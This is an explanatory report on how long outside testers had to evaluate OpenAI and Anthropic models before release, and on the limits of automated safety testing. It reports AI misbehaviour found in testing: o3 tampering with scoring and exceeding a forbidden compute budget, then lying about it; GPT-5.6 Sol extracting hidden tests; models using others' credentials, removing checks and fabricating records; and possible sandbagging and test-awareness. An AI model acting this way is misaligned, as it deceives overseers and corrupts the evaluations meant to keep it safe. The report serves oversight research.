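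A commenter called Daniel, apparently Daniel Kokotajlo, replied that he had warned colleagues in 2022 that testing for dangerous capabilities would be "worse than useless" if fine-tuning never became an important part of it. He wrote that everyone had agreed they would get there eventually, but that it was still not the norm almost three years later. He presumably feared that a low score on a weak test would reassure people who ought to be worried. The o3 results suggest that he overstated the problem, because OpenAI concluded from tests without such fine-tuning that its models were close to a dangerous threshold. A high score on a weak test is still informative, so the danger he described arises when the score is low.

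#### Whether a closed model needs the test

OpenAI could also have argued that fine-tuning for misuse matters mainly if someone steals the model. Outsiders need a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, to retrain it however they like, and OpenAI does not publish the weights of o3. Someone using o3 through OpenAI's service has to get past its refusals with prompts, and a helpful-only model is a good approximation of what that person could achieve. But theft was one of the dangers that the 2023 framework addressed, and the framework did not exempt models with secret weights.

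OpenAI did the full version of the test a few months later, when it prepared to publish the weights of gpt-oss. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (2025) describes "malicious fine-tuning", in which researchers tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating threats and trained the model on them with web access. For hacking, they trained it to solve puzzles from security competitions. The full paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), criticises earlier evaluations for studying only the released version of a model, since determined attackers may train it further. OpenAI was therefore able to run such tests in 2025, but it has not shown that it could have run them on o3 in the time it allowed for testing.

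The second Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI published the day before it released o3, no longer required tests of fine-tuned models. Adler objected to the change and wrote that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", although he said in the same post, which Fortune quoted, that he was happy overall to see the framework updated. OpenAI had released o1 and o3-mini while the requirement was still in force, so the charge that it broke its promise applies to those models. For o3, critics can fairly say that the company dropped the requirement just before it would have applied.

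### How far eight anonymous sources can show a trend

The eight sources included people inside and outside the company, and there were more of them than the Washington Post had for its report on GPT-4o. Their accounts are good evidence that several testers had little time, but much weaker evidence of how far the time had fallen, because the retellings do not say how many of the eight supported each claim. ZDNET attributed the account of GPT-4 to "sources", while Windows Central attributed the discovery after two months to one person.

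Unhappy testers are also more likely than satisfied ones to speak to a newspaper. OpenAI used more than 100 outside red teamers for GPT-4o alone, so the eight may be a small share of those who could have commented. Other o3 testers had more than a week; METR had 15 days. "Just days" describes what some testers experienced, and the typical experience could have been better.

The claim about o3 was also partly a forecast, since OpenAI had not announced a release date when the sources spoke. It released the model on 16 April, so anyone who had been testing o3 since 9 April or earlier had access for at least a week before the release. The testers could still have been right if they had to hand in their results several days before the launch, or if they counted from the arrival of a later checkpoint. Nobody can check the figure without knowing when each tester received a model and had to report.

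Showing a trend also takes more than two data points, all measured the same way. The story compares six months of testing for GPT-4 with days for o3, and the retellings give no figures for the models in between. One of those models, GPT-4o, had one week of final tests and about ten weeks of outside red teaming before launch. If "days" in 2025 means tests of a nearly finished model, the time was already that short in May 2024, so the reasoning models did not start the decline. If it means all the work testers were allowed to do, the time may have fallen sharply after GPT-4o.

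The six months spent testing GPT-4 may also be a poor baseline, because OpenAI may have taken unusual care with that one model. But the sources said they would normally have had several months, which suggests that long tests were not limited to GPT-4. This is stronger evidence if it came from people who had tested both older and newer models and could compare the time they were given.

Outsiders have to weigh anonymous testimony in this way because companies don't have to publish the dates. In City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, Kokotajlo pointed out that no law required companies to tell the public what their models could do, and said they were all in a hurry. Shayne Longpre, an AI researcher at MIT, told ZDNET that more time for testing was important, but that access for independent third parties mattered even more. He argued that no company's own testers could cover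 the range of flaws, languages and expertise involved.

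## What system cards and outside testers record about the time allowed

OpenAI has published some testing dates in its system cards, and a few outside testers have published their own. Published dates are better evidence than anonymous recollections because both the company and the tester can see them and object to errors. The record is incomplete, though, because OpenAI decides which dates to include in its system cards.

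The table's dates for GPT-4o, o1-preview, GPT-4.5, o3 and GPT-5.5 come from OpenAI's system cards. Those for GPT-4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model, come from miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which quotes system cards and METR's reports. These three rows are less reliable because an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, did the research. Although miclchen spot-checked and corrected it, he advises readers to consult the originals for verified information. SecureBio, the tester in the last row, is a non-profit that researches catastrophic biological risks.

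| Model and release | Tester | Recorded time | What the figure measures | Recorded by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Outside experts | About seven months, from August 2022 | Red teaming, counted from the start of recruitment | miclchen |
| GPT-4o, 13 May 2024 | Outside red teamers | About ten weeks, from early March | Red teaming before release | OpenAI |
| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | Outside red teamers | Five or six weeks, from early August | Red teaming before release | OpenAI |
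| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | METR | Six days, 3 to 9 September | From receiving the model to the end of the work | OpenAI |
| GPT-4.5, 27 February 2025 | METR | Seven days | Access window, with an earlier checkpoint | OpenAI (2025) |
| o3 and o4-mini, 16 April 2025 | METR | 15 days, or three weeks by METR's count | Length of the work, on earlier checkpoints | OpenAI and miclchen |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | METR | Three weeks, with access from 10 July | Length of the work, and start of the access window | miclchen |
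| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | Length of the work | miclchen |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | Eight days, 2 to 9 April | Access window, with two pre-release checkpoints | OpenAI |

### Red teaming shortened while METR's time grew

Red teaming before release fell from about seven months for GPT-4 to ten weeks for GPT-4o and five or six weeks for o1-preview. For GPT-4.5, OpenAI chose to reuse difficult prompts from the red teaming of o3-mini and of deep research, a ChatGPT tool that searches the web and writes reports, rather than do direct human red teaming. The company said the prompts were still a useful test because its models failed many of them. GPT-4.5 responded safely to 51 per cent of one set and 46 per cent of the other, compared with 50 and 40 per cent for GPT-4o.

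This decline supports the Financial Times's claim that testers had much longer with GPT-4 than with later models. The six months its sources remembered fit within the seven months on record. But those seven months start when OpenAI began recruiting experts, and miclchen found no statement of how long any of them had the model, so the true reduction is probably somewhat smaller than the one in the table.

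By contrast, METR's testing time grew. METR did its published work on GPT-4o after the launch, then had six days with o1-preview, seven with GPT-4.5, about two or three weeks with o3 and three weeks with GPT-5. The growth is smaller if the count for o1-preview starts earlier, because OpenAI had given METR an early version of the model on 26 August and the smaller o1-mini on 28 August. Counted that way, METR had 14 days with some version of o1, seven with GPT-4.5, 15 with o3, 21 with GPT-5 and 14 with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so most of its testing periods were close to two weeks.

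OpenAI had a reasonable excuse for the short time on GPT-4.5. It said the model was not at the frontier and scored below o1 and o3-mini on most of the catastrophic-risk tests. METR's quick experiments matched OpenAI's own results, which put GPT-4.5 between GPT-4o and o1. A tester can do less work on a model weaker than one already on sale, provided the early results are right.

OpenAI's "15 days" and METR's "only three weeks" for o3 may describe the same period, since 15 working days are three weeks. As miclchen quotes them, neither figure is specified as working or calendar days. OpenAI gave no durations for the other outside organisations that tested o3, so the testers who complained of having less than a week could have worked for any of these, for OpenAI, or on their own.

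METR's figures for GPT-4.5 and o3 are for earlier checkpoints, and OpenAI's hacking tests of o1-preview suggest that the choice of checkpoint can affect the results. Given 12 attempts at each puzzle, a near-final version solved 26.7 per cent of high-school puzzles and 2.5 per cent of professional ones, while the final version solved 43 per cent and 7.3 per cent. OpenAI called this a "nontrivial uplift", although it still rated the model Low for cybersecurity. The result counts against OpenAI's argument for relying on near-final checkpoints.

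The dates also show how long OpenAI had to act on outside testers' findings. METR finished its work on o1-preview three days before the release, which is enough time to cancel a launch but rarely enough to retrain a model and test it again. METR received the GPT-4.5 checkpoint only a week before the release, so its seven days ran almost up to the launch. For GPT-5, the gap was six days if counted from METR's preliminary results of 1 August. SecureBio's access to GPT-5.5 ended on 9 April 2026, two weeks before OpenAI published the system card.

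### Held's promise of more time

In July 2024, Lindsey Held told the Post that OpenAI had committed to allowing more time for its safety process, in response to complaints about one week of catastrophic-risk tests. The o1-preview system card mentions a "final sweep" of Preparedness tests before launch, the same expression OpenAI had used for GPT-4o, and the GPT-4.5 card describes the final sweep as automated. Neither card gives the dates when the sweep began or ended. Outsiders could check whether later models got more time if OpenAI published the day each launch candidate was ready and the day the Safety Advisory Group received the results, but it has not published those dates.

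The available dates show a mixed record on outside testing. METR tested GPT-4o after its launch but tested each of the next major models before release, and it had more time with GPT-5 than with any earlier model in the table. OpenAI can fairly call this an improvement. But o1-preview, the first new model after the promise, had about half as much red teaming before release as GPT-4o, and METR's testing time fell again after GPT-5.

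METR also received more information from OpenAI than it had before. For GPT-4.5 and o3, OpenAI shared some of its internal test results and helped METR interpret them. *Progress Report* (2025) calls METR's evaluation of GPT-5 "a big step forward". OpenAI had answered an "assurance checklist", a set of questions intended to reveal whether the test results could be misleading, and METR had used AI to review the model's reasoning for signs that it was underperforming on purpose. Running its usual tasks for another week would not have given METR either kind of evidence, so days of access are an imperfect measure of how well a company supports its testers.

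METR does not accept payment for this work, though it says companies provide access and free use of their models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that testers who depend on a developer's goodwill may feel pressure to soften their conclusions. Praise from METR might therefore deserve slightly less weight, and a complaint about short time deserves more.

### What METR found in o3

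METR's work on o3 shows what a capable outside team can do in two or three weeks. METR measures a model by its "time horizon", the length of tasks it can complete half of the time. OpenAI reported that METR estimated this at about an hour and a half for o3 and an hour and a quarter for o4-mini. Both models did better than other public models and than METR had predicted from past trends.

METR also found that o3 tried to cheat in roughly 1 per cent of all attempts, seeking a high score without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. The rate varied greatly between tasks. In one, METR asked o3 to make a calculation on a graphics processor run faster, and o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs. One of its methods was to replace the function that measured the time, so that the program appeared to finish almost instantly. METR scored successful cheating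 as zero when it calculated the time horizon.

A behaviour this rare is easy to miss. If a model cheats in exactly 1 per cent of its attempts, each independent of the others, the chance that a tester sees no cheating in *n* attempts is 0.99 to the power of *n*. For 24 attempts that is 79 per cent, and the tester needs about 300 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing any cheating. On the task where o3 cheated in a fifth of its runs, 24 attempts were almost certain to reveal it. A tester with only a few days will try fewer tasks, so finding the cheating depends more on picking the right one.

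In two or three weeks, METR could not settle what the cheating implied. It raised the possibility that o3 might sandbag, or hide its abilities during tests. METR saw no sign of deliberate sandbagging in the model's output, but it might not have been able to detect it there. It thought reliable detection would probably require access to the model's internal reasoning.

METR did not think its results showed that o3 posed significant catastrophic risks. But according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time*, METR said it had done the evaluation "in a relatively short time" and had tried only simple scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. It expected that more effort would produce higher scores. This was a milder version of the complaint that anonymous testers had made to the Financial Times, and METR made it under its own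 name.

Apollo Research also found dishonest behaviour in o3 and o4-mini, though OpenAI did not record how long Apollo's testing lasted. In one test, a model had a budget of 100 computing credits and was told not to change it. It raised the limit to 500 and, when an administrator asked about the unusual spending, claimed to have stayed within the original limit. Apollo thought catastrophic harm from such scheming was unlikely but said smaller harms were possible without proper monitoring.

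### Twenty working days

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, offers a standard for judging these periods. Developers who sign and follow this voluntary code are presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act. According to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), the code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Most of the models in the table, including GPT-4.5, came out before the code, so OpenAI broke no European rule by giving METR a week with GPT-4.5.

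The standard of 20 business days is four weeks, so one week is 25 per cent of it, two weeks are 50 per cent and three weeks are 75 per cent. The 15 days for o3 are 50 to 55 per cent of the standard if OpenAI meant calendar days, and 75 per cent if it meant business days. METR got access to GPT-5 exactly four weeks before the release, so OpenAI may have met the standard for that model, but METR's evaluation took only three of those weeks.

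Charnock and colleagues write that a team with one to three weeks can run public benchmarks, reuse its existing tools and try basic prompts and attacks, which often reveal only obvious weaknesses. With three weeks or less, they write, testers usually lack the time to design new tests, adapt old ones, build scaffolds for the particular model or rerun failed tests.

With a basic scaffold, o1-preview did worse than existing public models on METR's tasks because it struggled to use tools and respond to feedback. When METR adapted the scaffold slightly, partly by having the model choose among several options at each step, it did about as well as the best public model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. METR judged that only a small share of the remaining failures reflected real limits of the model. Because a little work had brought large gains and many of the failures looked fixable, METR could not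 confidently put an upper limit on what o1-preview could do.

SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5, including the Easter weekend, and only six were working days. The newer of the two checkpoints scored 52 per cent on a test of practical virology, higher than every human expert who had taken it. Three experts with doctorates also spent about 22 hours in total on open-ended questioning of the model, or roughly one working day each. SecureBio found that harmless-sounding requests could sometimes weaken the model's refusals, but it did not systematically test how well the safeguards would withstand a determined user. It therefore remained uncertain about the strength of the safeguards, which matters most for a model that OpenAI already treated as High risk in biology.

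Testers also lose some of their allotted days. Brundage and colleagues list faults that appear only after hours of testing, tight limits on how many requests a tester can send, and changes to the model during the evaluation that invalidate earlier results. They report that testing periods rarely exceed a few weeks, whereas certification in aviation and nuclear power takes months. Several of them work for METR or Apollo Research, which would benefit from longer access, but their description fits what METR and SecureBio reported about particular models.

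Longer access also has drawbacks. The company has to assign staff to help the testers and may have to delay the release. Charnock and colleagues point out that a model may change so much during 20 business days that the testers end up evaluating something quite different from what the company releases. To give testers that much time with the final model, the company would have to finish it about four weeks before launch. If the testers use an early checkpoint instead, their results may not fully apply to the released model unless they can repeat their main tests at the end. SecureBio said it planned to rerun its evaluations on the released version of GPT-5.5 because the checkpoints it had tested were slightly different.

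### Short access at Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also gave outside testers little time. The next table converts the recorded testing periods at both companies to working days. Charnock and colleagues report the periods for Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the other Anthropic figures come from miclchen.

| Model | Tester | Recorded time | Working days | Share of 20 days |
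|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | METR | 3 to 9 September 2024 | 5 | 25% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | METR | About one week | 5 | 25% |
| GPT-4.5 | METR | Seven days | 5 | 25% |
| o3 | METR | 15 days or three weeks | 10 to 15 | 50–75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Outside testers | One week | 5 | 25% |
| GPT-5 | METR | Three weeks | 15 | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Apollo Research and the UK institute | Less than a week | 5 at most | 25% at most |
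| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR | Two weeks | 10 | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | UK institute | Eight days from 13 November 2025 | 6 | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | UK institute | Three working days | 3 | 15% |
| GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | 2 to 9 April 2026 | 6 | 30% |

METR had about a week each to test GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are the closest comparison because OpenAI and Anthropic released them in the same month. No testing period for an Anthropic model in the table is longer than eight days, while METR had at least two weeks with three of the OpenAI models. According to miclchen, Anthropic acknowledged "fairly short notice" for the testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

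The testers did not always have enough time to reach a conclusion. For Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo Research received a first checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and a second on 26 January, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo expected the experiments it needed to take a significant amount of time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment.

These figures are strong evidence against the idea that OpenAI gave outside testers unusually little time in 2025. They are incomplete, because miclchen included only models with a published testing duration, and the testers were looking for different things. They also don't bear on the main complaint against OpenAI, because the Financial Times's sources were comparing the company with its own past rather than with its rivals.

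### Late and missing system cards

OpenAI's record has gaps because it published some system cards late and released at least one model without one. It published the GPT-4o card 87 days after the model's launch.

The delay was shorter for deep research, which OpenAI launched on 2 February 2025 for subscribers to its most expensive plan. It published the system card on 25 February, so customers used the tool for about three weeks before they could read the safety results or outsiders could check the work. By the time OpenAI released GPT-4.5 two days later, it had turned the red teaming of deep research into a test set for other models, which shows that it had done safety work on the tool.

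OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, explaining that it was not a frontier model. Six weeks earlier, it had described GPT-4.5 the same way but still published a card, which recorded the seven days METR had to test it. OpenAI may still have run the tests on GPT-4.1, but without a card, outsiders cannot tell how long they took or whether any outside group was involved. The release came in the same week that OpenAI was defending its testing of o3.

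The US and UK institutes tested a version of o1 before its full release in December 2024, but OpenAI did not include their results in its *o1 System Card* (2024). METR published its report on o1 on 31 January 2025, eight weeks after the release, according to the list of evaluations on its site. The list has no report on deep research, GPT-4.1 or GPT-5.5, although METR may have done work that it did not publish separately.

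SecureBio says in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* that its results for that 2026 model come from a checkpoint described to it as the representative launch candidate. This addresses much of the problem it had with GPT-5.5, where the checkpoints it tested differed from the released model.

The printed dates need checking. OpenAI's web version of the o3 card is dated 1 March 2024, more than a year before the model's release, and includes a section that OpenAI added eight days after the release. METR's list dates its o3 report 16 April 2025, the day OpenAI released the model.

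## OpenAI's reply that automation made testing faster

According to The Decoder, OpenAI responded to the Financial Times report of April 2025 by arguing, roughly, that a shorter testing period does no harm if testers can now do the same work in less time. The company credited automated tests, and Johannes Heidecke defended its balance between speed and thoroughness.

On 15 April, four days after the report, Obsolete, a freelance journalist's newsletter on AI, published a further reply from an OpenAI spokesperson. The spokesperson said "our safety practices continue to be really rigorous", suggested that it was not "very fair" to describe the testing as reduced, and pointed to the second Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had released the framework the same day, shortly after the newsletter contacted the company. It was released too late to show how carefully OpenAI had tested o3, but it does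 explain what the company meant by automation.

The reply doesn't address the testers' other complaint, that they had less time to reduce the risks they found. An automated test can expose a weakness overnight, but engineers still have to retrain the model or add a safeguard, then test again.

### Why OpenAI wanted quicker tests

In the framework, OpenAI said it automated testing because it was releasing models frequently. It said that advances in reasoning had allowed it to produce better models with less additional training. This differs slightly from what it told the newspaper, which was that testing took less time because the tests were efficient.

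OpenAI launched deep research, GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1 and o3 within eleven weeks in early 2025. One team running a three-week study with human participants for each of them, one after another, would have needed twelve weeks.

When OpenAI announced its new rules in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it promised that expert-led deep dives would continue "to ensure the scalable evaluations are measuring the right things". This check matters because the automated tests measure proxies for the danger. For example, a high score on questions about failed laboratory procedures is used as a proxy for the ability to help a novice make a weapon. OpenAI also said that testers should use the model's most capable settings, the best available scaffolds and a version that almost never refuses.

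The weak point is that the Safety Advisory Group relies largely on the automated scores to decide whether to order a deep dive. If a faulty test gives a dangerous model a low score, the group has little reason to order the study that would expose the fault. OpenAI also promised "periodic" deep dives, which would help, but set no interval for them. It commits to independent outside evaluation only if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible".

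These rules may soon change. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework.

### How the automated tests of o3 worked

OpenAI repeated its automated tests of o3 from training up to the launch candidates. The long-form questions about biological weapons show how much of the human work such tests can replace.

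OpenAI wrote the questions and detailed marking guides with Gryphon Scientific, a firm that had worked on dangerous biological agents for national security purposes. The questions cover five stages of making a weapon, from the first idea to release. A version of o1-preview without safeguards marked each answer against the guide. OpenAI compared the model's marks with a biosecurity expert's judgement, and adjusted both the guide and the autograder in response to the expert's comments. After that, engineers could test a new checkpoint on the same questions and get the marks without consulting the expert again.

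The saving is large, but it depends on that one comparison. OpenAI mentioned a single expert and did not say how often the expert and the autograder agreed. The autograder was also an older model than the one it marked. It could probably recognise the points listed in the guide, but may have undervalued a correct answer that the guide's writers had not thought of.

A program can grade hacking puzzles without human judgement, because it only has to check whether the model found a hidden piece of text. OpenAI ran more than 100 puzzles 16 times each for every version of the model, and nobody could supervise those 1,600-plus runs by hand in a week.

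Engineers can run an autograder at any time without booking it, whereas the human evaluators OpenAI kept on standby for GPT-4o could not start until the final model arrived.

### A time budget

Automation shortens a testing period only if it speeds up the tests that were delaying the release. When tests run side by side, the whole set takes as long as the slowest one, so faster question sets don't shorten the total if a study with human participants takes longer.

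Suppose a company has finished a model, and its staff mark four sets of answers by hand, one after another. Each set takes five working days, so *A* is 20 working days, or four weeks. At the same time, researchers run a three-week study of whether the model helps novices plan laboratory work. The company can release the model after four weeks.

If the company then automates the marking and runs all four sets at once in a single day, the total falls from four weeks to three, because the study still takes three weeks. Making the automated tests another ten times faster, or automating every other test, would not bring the release forward.

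If the company nevertheless releases the model after one week, something has happened to the study:

| What the company did | How the study fits into a week | What it gave up |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped the study | It no longer has one | Direct evidence of what people can do with the model |
| Shortened it | It uses fewer participants, easier tasks or no follow-up | Some of the study's power to detect an effect |
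| Ran it early | It starts on a checkpoint two weeks before the final model is ready | Certainty that the results apply to the released model |

More staff can shorten some studies, such as those held up by recruitment, but not studies with a fixed waiting period, like the week OpenAI left between its surveys on GPT-4o's voice.

Running the study early is the easiest of these choices to defend. The company can run its automated tests on both the checkpoint and the final model, and if the scores barely differ, it has a good argument that the study still applies. But OpenAI's reason for automating weakens that argument, because if a little extra training can now produce new abilities, a study of an earlier checkpoint goes out of date sooner.

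The public record suggests that OpenAI replaced some human studies with question sets. For GPT-4o, it had experts and novices work on questions about biological threats with and without the model's help. For o3, it listed four biology tests, all question sets that the model answered alone. People had taken at least three of the tests, but only to provide scores for comparison. OpenAI can reuse those scores for later models, so it saves time with each release, but it can't learn from such a comparison how much a novice would achieve with the model's help.

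OpenAI also removed a category of human study when it took persuasion out of the framework. Its stated reason was that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. There was also a practical argument for removing it, as Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that a safety researcher outside the company considered the risk difficult to evaluate before release. The tests of GPT-4o's persuasiveness had needed people whose opinions could change, and the Preparedness tests of o3 included no such study. Any time OpenAI saved this way came from testing for fewer dangers, not from testing for the same dangers faster.

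### What automation improves

OpenAI's reply still has a good deal of truth in it. Automated tests can start months before a launch, so the company finds out early if a model is becoming dangerous. They also let the company test the same abilities on every checkpoint and so notice late changes. When the final o1-preview did much better on hacking puzzles than a near-final version, OpenAI could see the difference because it had run the puzzles on both.

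Automated tests are easy to repeat, which also improves elicitation. If a model has a 7 per cent chance of solving a puzzle on each independent attempt, a tester who tries once will usually conclude that it can't. With 12 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.93¹², or about 58 per cent. OpenAI scored o3's hacking on 12 attempts per puzzle, which is a stricter test of danger than one careful attempt watched by an expert.

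Automation can also let developers reuse the work of human testers. Before the release of o3 and o4-mini, red teamers spent about 1,000 hours trying to get dangerous biological help, and flagged 309 unsafe conversations. OpenAI then ran those conversations through a new monitor, a model that reads replies and can block them. The monitor would have missed four, a catch rate of 98.7 per cent. The company can repeat the check on each new version of the monitor without paying for another 1,000 hours.

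OpenAI acknowledged that the recorded conversations in this example do not include attackers who try something else after the monitor blocks them. The company relies on human monitoring for those attackers.

### Where the scores stop being reliable

OpenAI described its o3 results as a lower bound on the model's abilities. Some of the reasons are unrelated to how long testers had, but several would have taken more human work to address.

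OpenAI wrote that the long-form questions in one biology test were reaching saturation, the point at which most models score so highly that the test no longer distinguishes between them. Its coding interview questions seemed to have reached that point already. On a set of 350 virology questions, every model, including GPT-4o, scored above the average for human experts, though OpenAI had rated GPT-4o Low for biological risk.

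A saturated test errs towards caution, since a high score is a warning. But it can't show whether a model is just below a threshold or well past it, which is what OpenAI was trying to find out about o3 in biology. To replace the test, experts have to write harder questions and check that the autograder can mark the answers. OpenAI said it was investing in harder tests.

Some automated grades were wrong. Human graders make mistakes too, but an autograder repeats the same mistake in every run until someone notices it. OpenAI corrected the infrastructure for a test that asks models to reproduce changes made by its engineers, after finding that the infrastructure misgraded a minority of the tasks. It estimated that earlier models might gain between 1 and 5 percentage points. In July 2025, more than three months after releasing o3, it also published corrected results for SWE-Lancer, a set of paid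 freelance programming jobs. Neither correction changed a risk rating.

Automated scoring had a different limit in a simulated attack on an online shop's network. No model could complete the attack without being given part of the solution, so OpenAI used software to record which steps each model reached. But the software could not easily tell whether some steps, such as running code on a remote machine, had succeeded. OpenAI left several of these steps out and called its analysis only a rough measure of progress. A specialist could have filled some of the gaps by reading the logs, but that would have taken the specialist's time.

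Automated tests can still go unfinished. Apollo Research planned up to five runs of each of its sabotage tests on o3 and o4-mini. Because of "operational constraints", it ran some tests fewer times, in some cases only once, and got no results for certain tests of o3. It did not say what the constraints were, so short access is only one possible cause. It called its assessment a conservative lower bound.

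#### Models that recognise a test

Automated safety tests assume that a model behaves in a test as it would with real users, and running more tests doesn't help if that assumption is wrong. Later work at OpenAI by Hsu and Arnesen (2026), *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, checked the assumption for six models by comparing their behaviour in a test of whether they respect warnings with their behaviour in comparable situations in real use.

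All six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Their reasoning mentioned being under evaluation in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test cases, compared with 4.6 to 23.5 per cent in real use. Their guess about the test's purpose mattered most. They succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time when they correctly guessed that it concerned respecting warnings, but 22.8 per cent when they guessed that the aim was to resist malicious instructions hidden in the material.

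Hsu and Arnesen then changed what they told the models. Telling them only that this was an evaluation made no significant difference, but naming the right or wrong purpose moved the success rate substantially up or down. This is better evidence than the comparison with real use, which depends on roughly matched cases. The study shows that a fixed test can make a model look worse than it is. It does not show that o3's scores were wrong, because it covers behaviour rather than dangerous knowledge and OpenAI published it more than a year and a half after o3's release.

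OpenAI now says that each generation of models is better at recognising when it is being tested, so a test setting that seemed realistic to one model may look artificial to its successor. Engineers then have to rebuild the test, which means repeating some of the work that automation saved.

OpenAI has since automated more than fixed question sets. *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes monitoring models during training and use, and audits in which other AI systems look for faults. Infobae reported that these auditors had caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and fabricating records. Such audits address one objection to automated tests, that they cover only dangers somebody has already thought of. OpenAI described this work in December 2026, and nothing in the o3 card suggests that OpenAI had such auditors in April 2025.

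### The score of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that shows how much can still depend on judgement after the automated runs have finished. METR had the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning, so it was not testing an outdated version. It used its usual suite of software tasks to estimate the model's time horizon.

The model cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same basic software. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to mark it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it chose to count these attempts.

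| How METR counted the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out altogether | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. Excluding the cheating is not neutral either, because it left METR without data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

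METR still used other test results that OpenAI had shared, and the long-term trend in AI progress, to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of existing models in software and research. It therefore did not think the model had reached the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. People weighed several kinds of evidence to make that judgement, which no autograder could have produced from the scores.

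This case counts against a simple version of OpenAI's reply, in which testing is finished once the automated tests have run. It also gives limited support to measuring safety by days of access, because more weeks with the same tasks would have produced more cheating and the same three figures. METR wrote that traditional testing before release cannot establish whether models are learning to hide bad behaviour from monitors, since that requires deep access to a company's internal systems. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, though METR said the review did not change its conclusions.

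### What OpenAI still did by hand

OpenAI's practice after April 2025 suggests that it did not regard automated tests as a full replacement for experts. For GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a computer, OpenAI invited a panel of specialists to try their own biological scenarios with a helpful-only model and score how much it would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves. OpenAI said experts could bring judgement and real-world context that fixed tests alone might miss.

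For gpt-oss, whose weights it published, OpenAI spent several weeks exchanging results and recommendations with outside reviewers. It changed how it trained the model for the worst-case tests in response to their comments. Reviewers have to read the results, raise objections and wait for new runs, so faster computers shorten only part of the exchange.

By November 2026, OpenAI had acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its new requirements, which include a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next, "slow the pace of model releases". OpenAI introduced them after a serious security incident that July, for models much more capable than o3. They therefore do not prove that o3 needed more testing time, but they suggest that the company no longer expects efficiency gains to offset all the extra work.

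### Figures that would settle it

OpenAI could test its explanation by publishing the hours of expert work behind each release. If automation freed specialists for harder cases, those hours should have stayed level or risen while the number of days fell, whereas both should have fallen if testing became less thorough. OpenAI has reported 1,000 hours of biological red teaming for o3 and o4-mini, but that figure covers only one risk. There is no matching total for GPT-4o, for which OpenAI gave the number of outside red teamers instead.

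The number of hours spent on testing would not be enough to judge OpenAI's claim. A thousand hours is 25 working weeks, which could mean five people for five weeks or 25 people for one. Only the smaller group would have had later weeks in which to follow up on its findings. OpenAI would also need to give the start and end dates of each human study and the model checkpoint it used. A list of the tests dropped since GPT-4 would show how much of the time saved came from running fewer tests.

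The quality of the automated tests is easier to establish. OpenAI could report how often its autograders agree with experts on answers from the newest model, and how often deep dives have contradicted automated scores. If deep dives almost never find a danger that the quick tests missed, Heidecke's balance was reasonable.

Even OpenAI may find some of these figures hard to assemble. The spokesperson told Obsolete that OpenAI had divided its preparedness work among several teams by April 2025, and the head of the original team had moved to another job weeks earlier. A former employee told the newsletter that safety procedures were so siloed that staff could not really tell what OpenAI had promised, whether it had kept those promises, or who was working on them.

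## Whether the shorter windows followed rivals' launches

People inside OpenAI blamed competition for the hurried testing of both GPT-4o and o3, though the company denied this for GPT-4o. Outsiders can check part of this dispute against public launch dates, without relying on anonymous sources. But those dates show only when testing had to end, and OpenAI rarely publishes when it began.

### What the claim requires

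The time available for testing, *W*, is the launch date *L* minus the start date *S*:

*W* = *L* − *S*

Suppose OpenAI plans to give testers the final model on 1 March and launch it on 22 March, leaving 21 days for testing. A rival then announces a product, and OpenAI brings its launch forward by ten days. The testers lose all ten days if the model still reaches them on 1 March. They lose six if engineers deliver it four days early, and none if it arrives ten days early.

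The claim that competition shortened testing therefore has three parts, and each needs its own evidence.

| Part of the claim | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|
| A rival's plans affected OpenAI's launch date | An earlier schedule with a different date, or an explanation from someone who helped set the date |
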